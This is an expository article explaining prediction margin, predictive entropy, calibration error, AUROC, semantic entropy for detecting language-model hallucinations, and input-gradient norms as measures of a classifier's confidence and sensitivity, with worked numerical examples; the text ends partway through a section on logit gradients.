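# Prediction margin, predictive entropy and input-gradient norm as measures of a classifier's confidence and sensitivity

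## What a classifier outputs, and what confidence and sensitivity mean

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class on a fixed list, such as one of three diseases or "normal" for a retinal scan, or one of a thousand kinds of object for a photograph. Classifiers built on neural networks usually return a probability for every class, and the class with the largest probability is the prediction. People usually judge such a network by its accuracy, the share of its predictions that match the true class. Measuring accuracy requires labelled inputs.

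Prediction margin and predictive entropy summarise how a trained classifier spreads probability across the classes, such as whether one class holds nearly all of it or several classes share it. The input-gradient norm measures how fast the output changes as the input changes. Researchers tend to use "confidence" as a technical term for the shape of the probabilities and "sensitivity" as one for the response to the input. A network can be highly confident in this sense while putting 99% of the probability on the wrong class.

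### From input to predicted class

A network that classifies photographs as cat, dog or fox receives each photograph as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Its layers turn that list into a shorter list of features, and a final layer turns the features into one raw score per class, called a logit. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, write this last step as z = Wφ + b, where φ is the list of features, W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of offsets and z is the list of logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative.

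Suppose the logits are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their sum is 11.11, and the probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The classifier predicts "cat", with a top-class probability of 0.665. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so logits of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same result.

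Softmax assigns probabilities to the classes for any input, including one that belongs to none of them. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits and found an average top-class probability of 91%. Until someone has compared these outputs with real outcomes, they are probabilities only in the sense that they are positive and sum to one.

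Training usually lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the true class. The loss is 0.41 if the photograph shows a cat, 1.41 if it shows a dog, and 2.41 if it shows a fox. It approaches zero only as the probability on the true class approaches 1, so training keeps raising that probability long after the predicted class is correct, which affects calibration.

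The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two largest logits tie, so that an arbitrarily small step in the right direction changes the predicted class. The cat and dog logits for our photograph differ by 1, but the photograph's distance from the boundary in pixel space also depends on how fast that gap shrinks as the image changes. If moving in the direction that narrows the gap fastest reduces it by 0.1 per unit of distance, and the rate stays constant, the boundary is ten units away. If the constant rate is 10 per unit, the boundary is a tenth of a unit away, even though the photograph's three logits are the same.

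### The three measures

The probability margin is the largest predicted probability minus the second largest, here 0.665 − 0.245 = 0.42. The predictive entropy is the Shannon entropy of the whole distribution, which is minus the sum of each probability times its logarithm, here 0.83 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The input-gradient norm is the length of the vector of derivatives of one specified output, such as the loss or a logit, with respect to every input coordinate. In practice, people usually square it and average over many examples.

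Margin runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the prediction becomes more decisive, while entropy falls. With three classes, entropy runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 1.10, when all three are equally likely. The cat example has about three quarters of the largest possible entropy, although "cat" has nearly three times the probability of "dog". The example doesn't include a gradient norm, because the gradient depends on how the network computes the logits from the photograph.

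*TCPα* (2026), a paper on confidence scores for music classification, says that larger margins "indicate predictions that lie farther from the decision boundary". This is true by definition if distance is measured in probabilities, since the margin is zero at the boundary. A larger margin also means that the input itself is farther from the boundary only to the extent that the network's output changes at a similar rate everywhere.

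### Decisive, right, calibrated, stable

We call a network decisive on an input when the margin is large and the entropy is small. Decisiveness doesn't settle any of three other questions, though people often treat it as if it did.

| Property | Meaning | What it takes to check |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive | One class holds most of the probability | The network's output |
| Right | The predicted class is the true class | A label |
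| Calibrated | Stated probabilities match how often predictions are right | Many labelled predictions |
| Stable | Small changes to the input leave the predicted class alone | Altered copies of the input |

The simplest case is a prediction that is decisive but wrong. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) looked at predictions with a top-class probability of at least 0.90, which forces the probability margin to be at least 0.80. There were about 600 of these per run, and about 15 of them were wrong. Some errors are expected at these probabilities, so a 2.5% error rate is not alarming in itself. But deployed vision systems accept confident predictions automatically, as Shin and Kim point out, so nobody reviews these errors.

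A classifier is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. In the standard example, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. To check this, one sorts predictions into bins by top-class probability and compares the average probability in each bin with the accuracy there. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Suppose 60 predictions have a top-class probability of about 0.9 and 48 of them are right, while another 40 have a probability of about 0.6 and 24 of them are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

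A network can be decisive without being calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer network, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They attribute this overconfidence to the training loss, because a large network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can lower the loss further only by raising the probabilities it assigns to the correct classes. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test loss got worse.

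That result does not hold for all neural networks, though it is often repeated as if it did. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that newer image models tend to give probabilities that are too low on familiar data. One such model, ConvNeXt, reached 86.2% accuracy on the ImageNet photograph collection with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer reached 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. They then applied temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's logits by a single fitted constant. This lowered ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 without changing any predicted class, so its accuracy stayed the same.

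ECE has no sign, so a value of 0.094 alone does not show whether the probabilities are too high or too low. It also depends on the bins. Kalita and Singh use 15 bins of equal width, while Hekler and colleagues use 15 bins with equal numbers of predictions, so close comparisons between the two papers are unreliable.

Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, not of a single one, as Valdenegro-Toro (2026) states in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. The cat photograph's 0.665 is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated by itself, but we can check whether about two thirds of all predictions near 0.665 are right. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) notes that a well-calibrated model may output 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for both an easy case and a hard one. Perfect calibration also doesn't imply high accuracy, as *Foundations of Reliable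 Inference* (2026) observes. A network that is right 60% of the time and assigns 0.6 to every prediction is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't help identify the errors.

Classifiers can make confident but unstable predictions on tabular data as well as on images. Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates*, studied classifiers on seven tabular datasets and looked for confident predictions that flip when a group of related fields goes missing or becomes noisy. Confidence did not reliably identify these brittle predictions. When reviewers could check 20% of cases, choosing them by confidence or energy scores (the latter computed from all the logits together) caught between 32% and 37% of the brittle ones. Losing a whole field is a large change, though, so this test counts predictions as unstable more readily than one that makes only small changes.

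Kalita and Singh made six mild changes to each image: a two-degree rotation, slightly higher brightness, slightly higher contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG recompression. Label stability is the share of these changes that leave the predicted class the same. The figures below are for one network design, ResNet-18, with its final layer retrained for each of four datasets.

| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE | Label stability |
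|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.864 | 0.009 | 0.912 |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 0.948 | 0.048 | 0.974 |
| Intel-Scene (scenery) | 0.911 | 0.014 | 0.978 |
| OCTMNIST (retinal scans) | 0.629 | 0.115 | 0.913 |

The CIFAR-10 and OCTMNIST networks are equally stable, but their accuracies are 86% and 63%. STL-10 has the best accuracy but a worse ECE than two of the others. The OCTMNIST stability is slightly overstated because the two-degree rotation left those tiny images unchanged and so could never flip a prediction. Counting only the other five alterations lowers it to about 0.90, which hardly changes the comparison.

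A classifier can become much more stable with almost no change in accuracy. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, took a small image transformer with 70.4% accuracy on ImageNet and found that randomly shifting the picture changed about 16% of its predictions. After they redesigned the layers that react to exact pixel positions, shifting changed fewer than 1% of predictions, and accuracy was 70.5%. The shifts wrapped pixels around from one edge of the picture to the other, which is gentler than moving a camera.

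### AUROC, or how well a score ranks

Much of the evidence on margin and entropy is reported as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When the task is to find errors, the positive cases can be the correct predictions and the score can be the margin.

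For example, three correct predictions might have margins of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two wrong ones margins of 0.5 and 0.1. Pairing each correct prediction with each wrong one gives six pairs. The correct prediction has the larger margin in every pair except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every margin in the example leaves it at 0.83, whereas halving the top-class probabilities would ruin a network's calibration. A score can therefore be misleading at face value but useful for ranking predictions. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, wrong predictions had an average top-class probability of 86% for the digit classifier and 80% on CIFAR-10. Yet top-class probability separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.97 on the digits and 0.93 on CIFAR-10, because the correct predictions mostly scored even higher.

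AUROC also does not depend on how rare errors are. The CIFAR-10 network was wrong on about 5% of test images, so most of the low-scoring predictions flagged as suspected errors can be false alarms even at an AUROC of 0.93. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also report precision, the share of flagged predictions that are errors. Averaged over possible cut-offs, this network's precision was 43%, compared with about 5% for random flagging, so on average more than half of the flags were false alarms.

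### Why people use such summaries

The main advantage of margin and entropy is that they take little computation. A single forward pass, the ordinary run of an input through the network, produces the logits, and a few lines of arithmetic then give both measures. Valdenegro-Toro stresses that entropy needs only the prediction, not the true label, and the same is true of the margin. A deployed system can therefore compute both on every input it receives, whereas accuracy and calibration cannot be measured until labels arrive. Testing stability directly needs no labels either, but it takes more computation. Kalita and Singh alter each image in six ways, which requires seven forward passes per image, and in their timings this was between 8 and 15 times slower than a single pass.

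Computing the input-gradient norm takes a forward pass and a backward pass. It requires a label if one differentiates the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the true class, but not if one differentiates a logit.

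## Computing the probability margin and the predictive entropy

The probability margin and the predictive entropy both come in several versions, so a network's "average margin" may refer to different quantities in different papers.

### Subtracting probabilities or subtracting logits

The cat photograph, with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, has a probability margin of 0.42. Its logits are 2, 1 and 0, so its logit margin, the largest logit minus the second largest, is 1. To see how the two relate, write S for the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Softmax gives class a the probability e^(z_a)/S and class b the probability e^(z_b)/S. Dividing one by the other cancels S:

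p_a / p_b = e^(z_a) / e^(z_b) = e^(z_a − z_b)

The ratio of the top two probabilities is the exponential of the logit margin. The photograph has a logit margin of 1, and e^1 ≈ 2.72 matches 0.665/0.245 up to rounding. A logit margin of 3 makes the top class about 20 times as probable as the runner-up, whatever the other classes' logits are.

The probability margin, which is the difference between the top two probabilities, depends on the other classes. It equals p₁(1 − e^(−m)), where p₁ is the top-class probability and m is the logit margin, and p₁ shrinks as the other classes gain probability. If cat and dog were the only classes, logits of 2 and 1 would give a probability margin of 0.46. Adding the fox lowers it to 0.42. If the top class instead has nine competitors, each with a logit of 1, the probability margin is 0.15. The logit margin is 1 in all three cases. Probability margins therefore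 tend to be smaller when there are more classes, so comparing the average probability margin of a 10-class network with that of a 1,000-class network is not very informative.

Logit margins are more useful than probability margins for comparing very confident predictions. In a two-class network, logit margins of 10 and 20 give probability margins of 0.9999 and 0.999999996, which most tables would print as 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the top probability rounds to exactly 1 once the logit margin passes about 17, so probabilities can't rank predictions beyond that point. However, logit margins have no upper limit, and doubling all of a network's logits doubles its logit margins without changing any predicted class.

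Each version of the margin also limits when the predicted class can change. Suppose a disturbance moves every probability by at most 0.05. The top probability can fall by 0.05 while the runner-up rises by 0.05, so the prediction can change only if the probability margin is 0.10 or less. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) applies this rule to text classifiers whose probabilities shift slightly when a server using low-precision arithmetic processes the same text in a different batch. All 375 label changes in the experiment satisfied the condition, but only 56.5% of the predictions that satisfied it changed, so the rule can show that a prediction won't change but not that it will. Kalita and Singh prove the corresponding rule for logits, that the prediction can change only if the logit margin is at most √2 times the length of the vector of logit changes.

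### Top two classes, or true class against best rival

Both margins so far compare the network's two top-ranked classes. If the true class is known, one can instead take its probability and subtract the largest probability among the other classes. The result is negative when the network is wrong.

| Margin | Photograph shows a cat | Photograph shows a dog | Photograph shows a fox | Needs a label |
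|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top two, probabilities | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | No |
| Top two, logits | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| True class against best rival, probabilities | 0.42 | −0.42 | −0.575 | Yes |
| True class against best rival, logits | 1 | −1 | −2 | Yes |

The true-class margin comes from work on boosting, a method that trains many weak classifiers and combines their votes. *Boosting the Margin* (Schapire, Freund and colleagues, 1998) defined an example's margin as the number of votes for the correct label minus the most votes for any incorrect one, and used the distribution of these margins over the training examples to explain why voting methods do well on new data. In support vector machines, the margin is instead the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training examples, and training picks the boundary that makes this distance as large as possible.

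The true-class margin is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong, so its average depends on both accuracy and decisiveness. If a network classifies 90 of 100 inputs correctly and has a top-two margin of 0.8 on all 100, its average top-two margin is 0.8, but its average true-class margin is at most 0.64, since each error contributes −0.8 or less. Anyone who reports a "mean margin" on labelled data should specify which one, because the gap between them grows with the number of confident errors.

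The probability of the true class is a weaker substitute for the true-class margin. As *TCPα* explains, this probability is below one half for every error, since some other class must have more. But it can also be below one half for a correct prediction. With ten classes, a true-class probability of 0.3 could come from a right or wrong prediction, whereas a true-class margin of 0.1 always means the prediction is right.

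The names vary too. *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection* (Tran, Sander and colleagues, 2025) uses "confidence score" for the top-two probability margin. *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers* (Mandelbaum and Weinshall, 2017) uses "max margin" for the top-class probability alone. For the cat photograph, the top-two margin is 0.42 and the top-class probability is 0.665, so it's worth checking the formula before comparing numbers.

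### Summarising margins over many examples

A network has one margin per input, and most reports reduce these to a single number, usually the mean, which can hide inputs with small margins. Suppose network A has a margin of 0.99 on eight inputs and 0.05 on two, while network B has a margin of 0.80 on all ten. Their means are nearly equal, at 0.802 for A and 0.80 for B. The medians are 0.99 and 0.80, which makes A look better, but the lowest fifth of margins averages 0.05 for A and 0.80 for B, which makes A look much worse.

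The best way to summarize margins across a dataset depends on the purpose of the summary. Small disturbances are most likely to overturn near-ties. In the batching experiment from *Same Text, Different Prediction*, 30.6% of predictions with margins below 0.01 changed label, compared with 0.18% of those with margins of 0.25 or more. If near-ties make up 2% of the data, they have little effect on the mean margin. A low percentile, such as the 5th, or the share of predictions below a fixed margin describes them more directly. For logit margins, the median is safer than the mean because these margins have no upper limit, and a few very large values can dominate the mean.

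### Entropy of one prediction

The predictive entropy of a distribution with probabilities p₁ to p_K over K classes is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_K ln p_K)

For the cat photograph, the three −p ln p terms are 0.271 for cat, 0.344 for dog and 0.217 for fox, which sum to an entropy of 0.83. Dog contributes more than cat, although it is less probable, because −p ln p is largest when p is about 0.37 and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

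The entropy is the average cross-entropy loss the network would have if its own probabilities were right. For the photograph, the possible losses are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41, and weighting them by the probabilities of cat, dog and fox gives 0.83 again. If the average loss on a labelled test set is well above the average entropy, the network is overconfident overall.

A class with probability zero adds nothing to the entropy, but a computer that evaluates ln 0 directly will return an error or an undefined value. Computing the entropy from the logits avoids this. Since −ln p_i equals ln S − z_i, the entropy equals ln S minus the probability-weighted average of the logits, which for the photograph is 2.41 − 1.58 = 0.83.

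Claude Shannon introduced this measure in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) to quantify information. He noted that the base of the logarithm only sets the unit. Base 2 gives bits, and base e gives what he called natural units, now usually "nats". One bit is 0.693 nats, so the photograph's entropy is 0.83 nats or 1.20 bits. Papers don't always state the unit, which matters because an entropy in bits is 44% larger than the same entropy in nats.

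The largest possible entropy is ln K, which a network reaches when it gives every class the same probability. For a thousand classes, ln K is 6.91 nats. Some researchers therefore divide the entropy by ln K, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. The photograph's normalised entropy is 0.76.

Entropies can also be made easier to interpret by taking the exponential, which gives the number of equally likely classes that would have the same entropy. For the photograph this is 2.3. Adding classes to which the network gives zero probability leaves this number unchanged but lowers the normalised entropy. If the list also contained seven such animals, the photograph's entropy would stay at 0.83 nats, but its normalised entropy would fall from 0.76 to 0.36.

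### Averaging entropies, or the entropy of an average

The standard way to summarise entropy over a dataset is to compute it for each input and then average. Averaging the probabilities first and then computing the entropy of the result gives a different quantity. For example, if a two-class network predicts (1, 0) for one photograph and (0, 1) for another, each prediction has zero entropy, so the average entropy is zero. The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.69 nats, the maximum for two classes.

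The second number, the entropy of the average prediction, measures how evenly the network's predictions cover the classes. It would also be 0.69 for a network that answered (0.5, 0.5) to every input, so it does not show whether the individual predictions are confident. It is low for a network that confidently predicts the same class for every input. The entropy of the average is never smaller than the average of the entropies, and the gap between them measures how much the prediction depends on the input. If we instead average several networks' predictions for one input, the gap measures how much the networks disagree.

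Average entropy can be informative even when the individual values are not. In *Diagnosing GNN Failure Modes with Layer-Wise Probe Entropy*, Bao, Gonzàlez I Català and Liò (2026) studied graph neural networks, which classify linked items such as papers that cite one another. They froze each trained network, fitted a simple classifier to the output of every layer, and averaged the normalised entropy of its predictions over the test items. Across 24 combinations of dataset and network design, the change in average entropy from the input to the final layer correlated at −0.67 with the change in accuracy, so entropy mostly fell where accuracy rose.

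They then checked whether each item's entropy rose and fell from layer to layer along with its loss on the true class. For four-layer networks of one design, the average correlation was 0.63 on eight graphs where linked items tend to share a class, but only 0.13 on four graphs where linked items often belong to different classes. A fall in average entropy was therefore decent evidence of a better layer, but on the second kind of graph a single item's entropy was weak evidence of whether the network had classified it correctly.

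### Where margin and entropy disagree

With two classes, the margin and the entropy always rank predictions by decisiveness in the same order, because both depend only on the top-class probability. With three or more classes, the rankings can differ.

| Prediction | Margin | Entropy (nats) | Entropy ÷ ln K | Equivalent number of equally likely classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.03 | 0.94 | 2.8 |
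| 0.28, and nine classes at 0.08 | 0.20 | 2.17 | 0.94 | 8.8 |
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 2.1 |
| 0.6, and four classes at 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.23 | 0.76 | 3.4 |

The first two predictions have the same margin, but the second spreads its probability over far more classes and has about twice the entropy. The margin depends only on the two largest probabilities. Among ten-class predictions with a margin of 0.20, the entropy can be as low as 0.67 nats, when two classes at 0.6 and 0.4 share all the probability, or as high as the 2.17 nats in the table. Normalising the entropy hides the difference between the first two predictions, since both are close to the most even spread their number of classes allows.

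The margin and the entropy rank the last two predictions in opposite orders. The one with 0.50 and 0.49 is much less decisive by margin, because its top two classes are almost tied. It is more decisive by entropy, because it gives the third class almost no probability, while the other prediction leaves four alternatives plausible.

Entropy does not show whether one class is clearly ahead. A prediction split evenly between two classes has an entropy of 0.69 nats and a margin of 0. A ten-class prediction with 0.865 on one class and 0.015 on each of the other nine also has an entropy of 0.69 nats, but its margin is 0.85.

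The margin is better for judging how close the network is to predicting a different class, or which predictions a small disturbance could change. Entropy is better for judging how many classes remain plausible. For example, entropy can help a clinic decide whether a scan calls for one further test or a broad investigation, because it is lower when two diseases are tied than when the probability is spread evenly over ten.

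Active learning, in which a program chooses which unlabelled examples a person should label next, involves the same choice. The simplest rule picks the example with the lowest top-class probability. Margin sampling picks the one with the smallest gap between the top two probabilities, and entropy sampling picks the one with the highest entropy. The usual argument is that entropy is more suitable when the goal is to lower cross-entropy loss, and the margin when the goal is to reduce classification errors, because labelling a near-tie helps to separate the two leading classes. Experiments comparing the rules have had mixed results, so this argument is only a rough guide.

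Decisive predictions have a high margin but a low entropy, so combining or comparing the two measures requires reversing the sign of one. Mandelbaum and Weinshall use negative entropy for this reason. As Althoubi (2026) points out in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, an unnoticed reversal turns an AUROC of 0.72 into 0.28. An AUROC well below 0.5 is often the result of a sign error.

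### Language models as classifiers over tokens

A language model is also a classifier, whose classes are tokens (words or pieces of words). At each step it assigns a probability to every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The same formulas give the margin and entropy of this distribution. With 50,000 tokens, the largest possible entropy is 10.8 nats.

Unlike classes such as cat, dog and fox, tokens often don't exclude one another. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even when either would be a correct answer. Suppose a model gives 0.40 to "phone", 0.30 to "computer" and 0.30 to "PC". The most probable token is "phone", with a margin of 0.10 and an entropy of 1.09 nats. If "computer" and "PC" count as one answer, that answer becomes the most probable at 0.60, the margin rises to 0.20 and the entropy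 falls to 0.67 nats.

The margin can sometimes rule this problem out. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson et al., 2023) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about what to use to submerge oneself in water. The model assigns a probability of 0.55 to "whirlpool bath", 0.35 to "puddle" and 0.10 to text outside the choices. Even if all of the 0.10 belonged to synonyms of "puddle", its total would be only 0.45. In general, synonyms cannot change the answer when the probability outside the listed choices is smaller than the margin between the top two choices.

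This check requires the model's raw probabilities, because it depends on how much probability the model assigned to outputs other than the choices. People often rescale the probabilities of the choices to sum to one, which removes that information. Here, rescaling gives 0.61 and 0.39 and raises the margin from 0.20 to 0.22.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that when they listed the choices in the prompt and added two worked examples, synonyms could have affected at most 5% of the predictions of models trained to follow instructions. But concentrating the probability on the choices did not reliably improve accuracy, and listing the choices made accuracy substantially worse for some models trained only to predict the next token.

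When an answer has several tokens, each token has its own entropy. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) includes two common ways to combine them. The first adds the token entropies, and the second divides that sum by the number of tokens and by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The two methods can rank answers differently. A 20-token answer with 0.1 nats per token has a sum of 2.0 nats, while a two-token answer with 0.5 nats per token has a sum of 1.0. The long answer is therefore less certain by the first method, and the short one by the second. The sum grows with length, while dividing by length can hide one uncertain word, such as a date, among many predictable ones.

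### Entropy over meanings

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) addressed the synonym problem in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* by computing entropy over meanings instead of word sequences. They wanted to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the model may answer differently if asked again. In one example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the correct protein variant and sometimes another.

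Their procedure has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one logically implies the other, given the question, and a second language model judges whether they do.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers within each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to one, and compute the entropy of the result.

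Suppose ten samples contain "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "France's capital Paris" three times. The entropy is 1.09 nats if these count as three different answers, and zero if they count as one meaning. This calculation, which Farquhar and colleagues call the discrete variant, uses only the number of samples in each group. It works for models whose probabilities are unavailable, and in their tests it performed about as well as the full version.

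The tests covered five question sets and then-current models such as LLaMA 2 and Falcon. Averaged over 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over word sequences. Grouping answers by meaning helped a good deal, but semantic entropy still ranked about one in five pairs of a wrong and a right answer in the wrong order.

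The result depends on how the method groups answers by meaning. Asked when a broadcaster's digital service began, a model answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in two others. The method grouped these separately and flagged a correct answer as uncertain. It can also make the opposite mistake. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, OATML (2024), the Oxford research group behind the method, described a case in which it grouped "brain" and "central nervous system" together, although the difference mattered to the question. The group estimated that semantic entropy takes about ten times as much computing power as a single answer, and said that about five samples are enough.

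The entropy of five samples cannot exceed ln 5, or 1.61 nats, however many answers the model might produce. *HalluScan* (2026) therefore divides semantic entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples, which makes results from different sample sizes easier to compare. Small samples can also miss real variation. If a model gives one answer 70% of the time, all five samples will be that answer in about 17% of cases, and the measured entropy will be zero. With ten samples, this happens in about 3% of cases.

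To compare semantic entropy with token entropy, one must also sample the answers from the distribution used to compute the token entropy. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a small model that answers "D" to a multiple-choice question whose answer is B. The token entropy is 0.000 bits, but five samples give D, A, B, D and C, for a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. The paper presents this as uncertainty that token entropy misses. However, five draws from a distribution with practically all its probability on "D" would almost never produce three other letters. The samples must have come from a different distribution, perhaps because of a higher sampling temperature, which makes less likely tokens more common. The example is therefore better evidence for the effect of sampling settings than for the value of grouping answers by meaning.

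The more serious limit is that semantic entropy is zero for errors that a model repeats every time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not address these. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 samples per question and called an error self-consistent if every sample had the same meaning as the model's main answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.88 on other errors. Over four models and two question sets, its AUROC on self-consistent errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54.

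That result follows almost directly from the definition, because the entropy is zero when all the samples agree, and no correct answer can score lower. Tan and colleagues' more informative finding is that as models grew from a few billion parameters to about 70 billion, the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly, while other errors became much rarer. Semantic entropy can therefore catch a smaller share of the mistakes that larger models make. The share depends on the sampling settings, and Tan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which makes samples agree more often than the temperature of 1 used in the 2024 paper.

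The same weakness appears on questions about common misconceptions. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy scored only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of such questions. As expected, its average was higher for wrong answers (0.115) than for right ones (0.060), but both values are close to zero because the models had learned the misconceptions and repeated them consistently.

Althoubi tested whether reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, makes errors more uniform. Different models vary in many ways besides reasoning, so he used Qwen3 models, which can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights. He drew eight answers per problem on five benchmarks, at two model sizes, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. Reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons, including from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter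 model on a set of 500 mathematics problems. He could restrict nine of the comparisons to problems that both modes got wrong, and the probability rose in all nine, so the increase was not simply a result of reasoning leaving only the harder problems unsolved.

When a model gives the same wrong answer more often across samples, the entropy over its sampled answers is lower on the problems it gets wrong, so low entropy is weaker evidence that an answer is right. Reasoning also made errors less common, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. A reasoning model's low-entropy answers may therefore still be correct most of the time, because most of its answers are correct.

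Althoubi found a sharper change in another score that takes little compute, the average log-probability of the tokens in the final answer. In the same 8-billion-parameter model, a higher value predicted a correct answer with reasoning off but an error with reasoning on. A threshold set on such a score in one mode may therefore not work in the other, and the score's relationship to correctness may even reverse.

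## Computing the input-gradient norm

The input-gradient norm combines one derivative for each input coordinate. A 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph has 150,528 coordinates, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Like the margin, the norm has several versions, and its value depends on which output one differentiates, the units of the input and how one averages over examples.

### Which output to differentiate

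Suppose the cat photograph has only two pixels. Near this photograph, the cat logit rises by 3 for each unit of brightness added to the first pixel and by 4 for each unit added to the second. The dog logit also rises by 3 per unit for the first pixel but does not depend on the second, and the fox logit depends on neither. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input coordinate. Its rows correspond to the classes: (3, 4) for cat, (3, 0) for dog and (0, 0) for fox.

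| Output differentiated | Squared norm | What it measures | Needs a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at the true label, if the photograph shows a cat | 1.87 | How fast the loss on the correct answer changes | Yes |
| Loss at the true label, if it shows a dog | 7.15 | The same | Yes |
| Loss at the predicted label (cat) | 1.87 | How fast the probability of the network's own answer changes, on a log scale | No |
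| Top logit | 25 | How fast one raw score changes | No |
| Logit margin | 16 | How fast the gap to the runner-up changes | No |
| All logits | 34 | How fast the raw scores change together | No |
| All probabilities | 1.37 | How fast the predicted distribution changes | No |

For all logits together, the squared norm is the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, which is the sum of its squared entries (9 + 16 + 9 = 34). The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the average of the Jacobian's rows, weighted by the predicted probabilities, minus the row for the label. Here the weighted average is (2.73, 2.66). Subtracting the cat row leaves (−0.27, −1.34), which has a squared length of 1.87.

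If the label is "dog", the squared norm of the loss gradient is almost four times as large for the same network and photograph. An average computed with the dataset's labels therefore rises with the number of classification errors and wrong labels. Using the predicted label avoids this and works on unlabelled data.

The logit-margin gradient is the most direct choice for estimating how close a prediction is to changing. The cat and dog logits differ by 1, and the gap shrinks by at most 4 per unit of distance, so the decision boundary is a quarter of a unit away if that rate stays constant. Gradients of the loss at the predicted label and of the probabilities also depend on confidence, because they shrink towards zero as one class's probability approaches 1.

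Another label-free version averages the squared norm of the loss gradient over all possible labels, weighting each label by its predicted probability. For the photograph this gives 0.665 × 1.87 + 0.245 × 7.15 + 0.090 × 14.53 = 4.30. This average is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of a matrix that Sengupta and Anastasio (2026), in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*, use to study classifiers of retinal scans and chest X-rays. The matrix determines how much a small change to the input changes the predicted distribution, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. With two classes, the trace is the product of the two probabilities times the squared norm of the logit margin's gradient. Computing the trace takes one gradient per class, which is little computation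 for three retinal diagnoses but a lot for a thousand kinds of object.

Researchers have not settled on whether to differentiate the probabilities or the logits. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, differentiated the probabilities and found that the logit version predicted test performance less well. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) compared the two as penalties during training and found the logit version somewhat better. The two papers used the norm for different purposes, so neither result establishes which version to report.

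### Logit gradients can change while predictions stay the same

Adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the loss, its gradient and every prediction also stay the same. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that this addition can still change the logit gradients arbitrarily.

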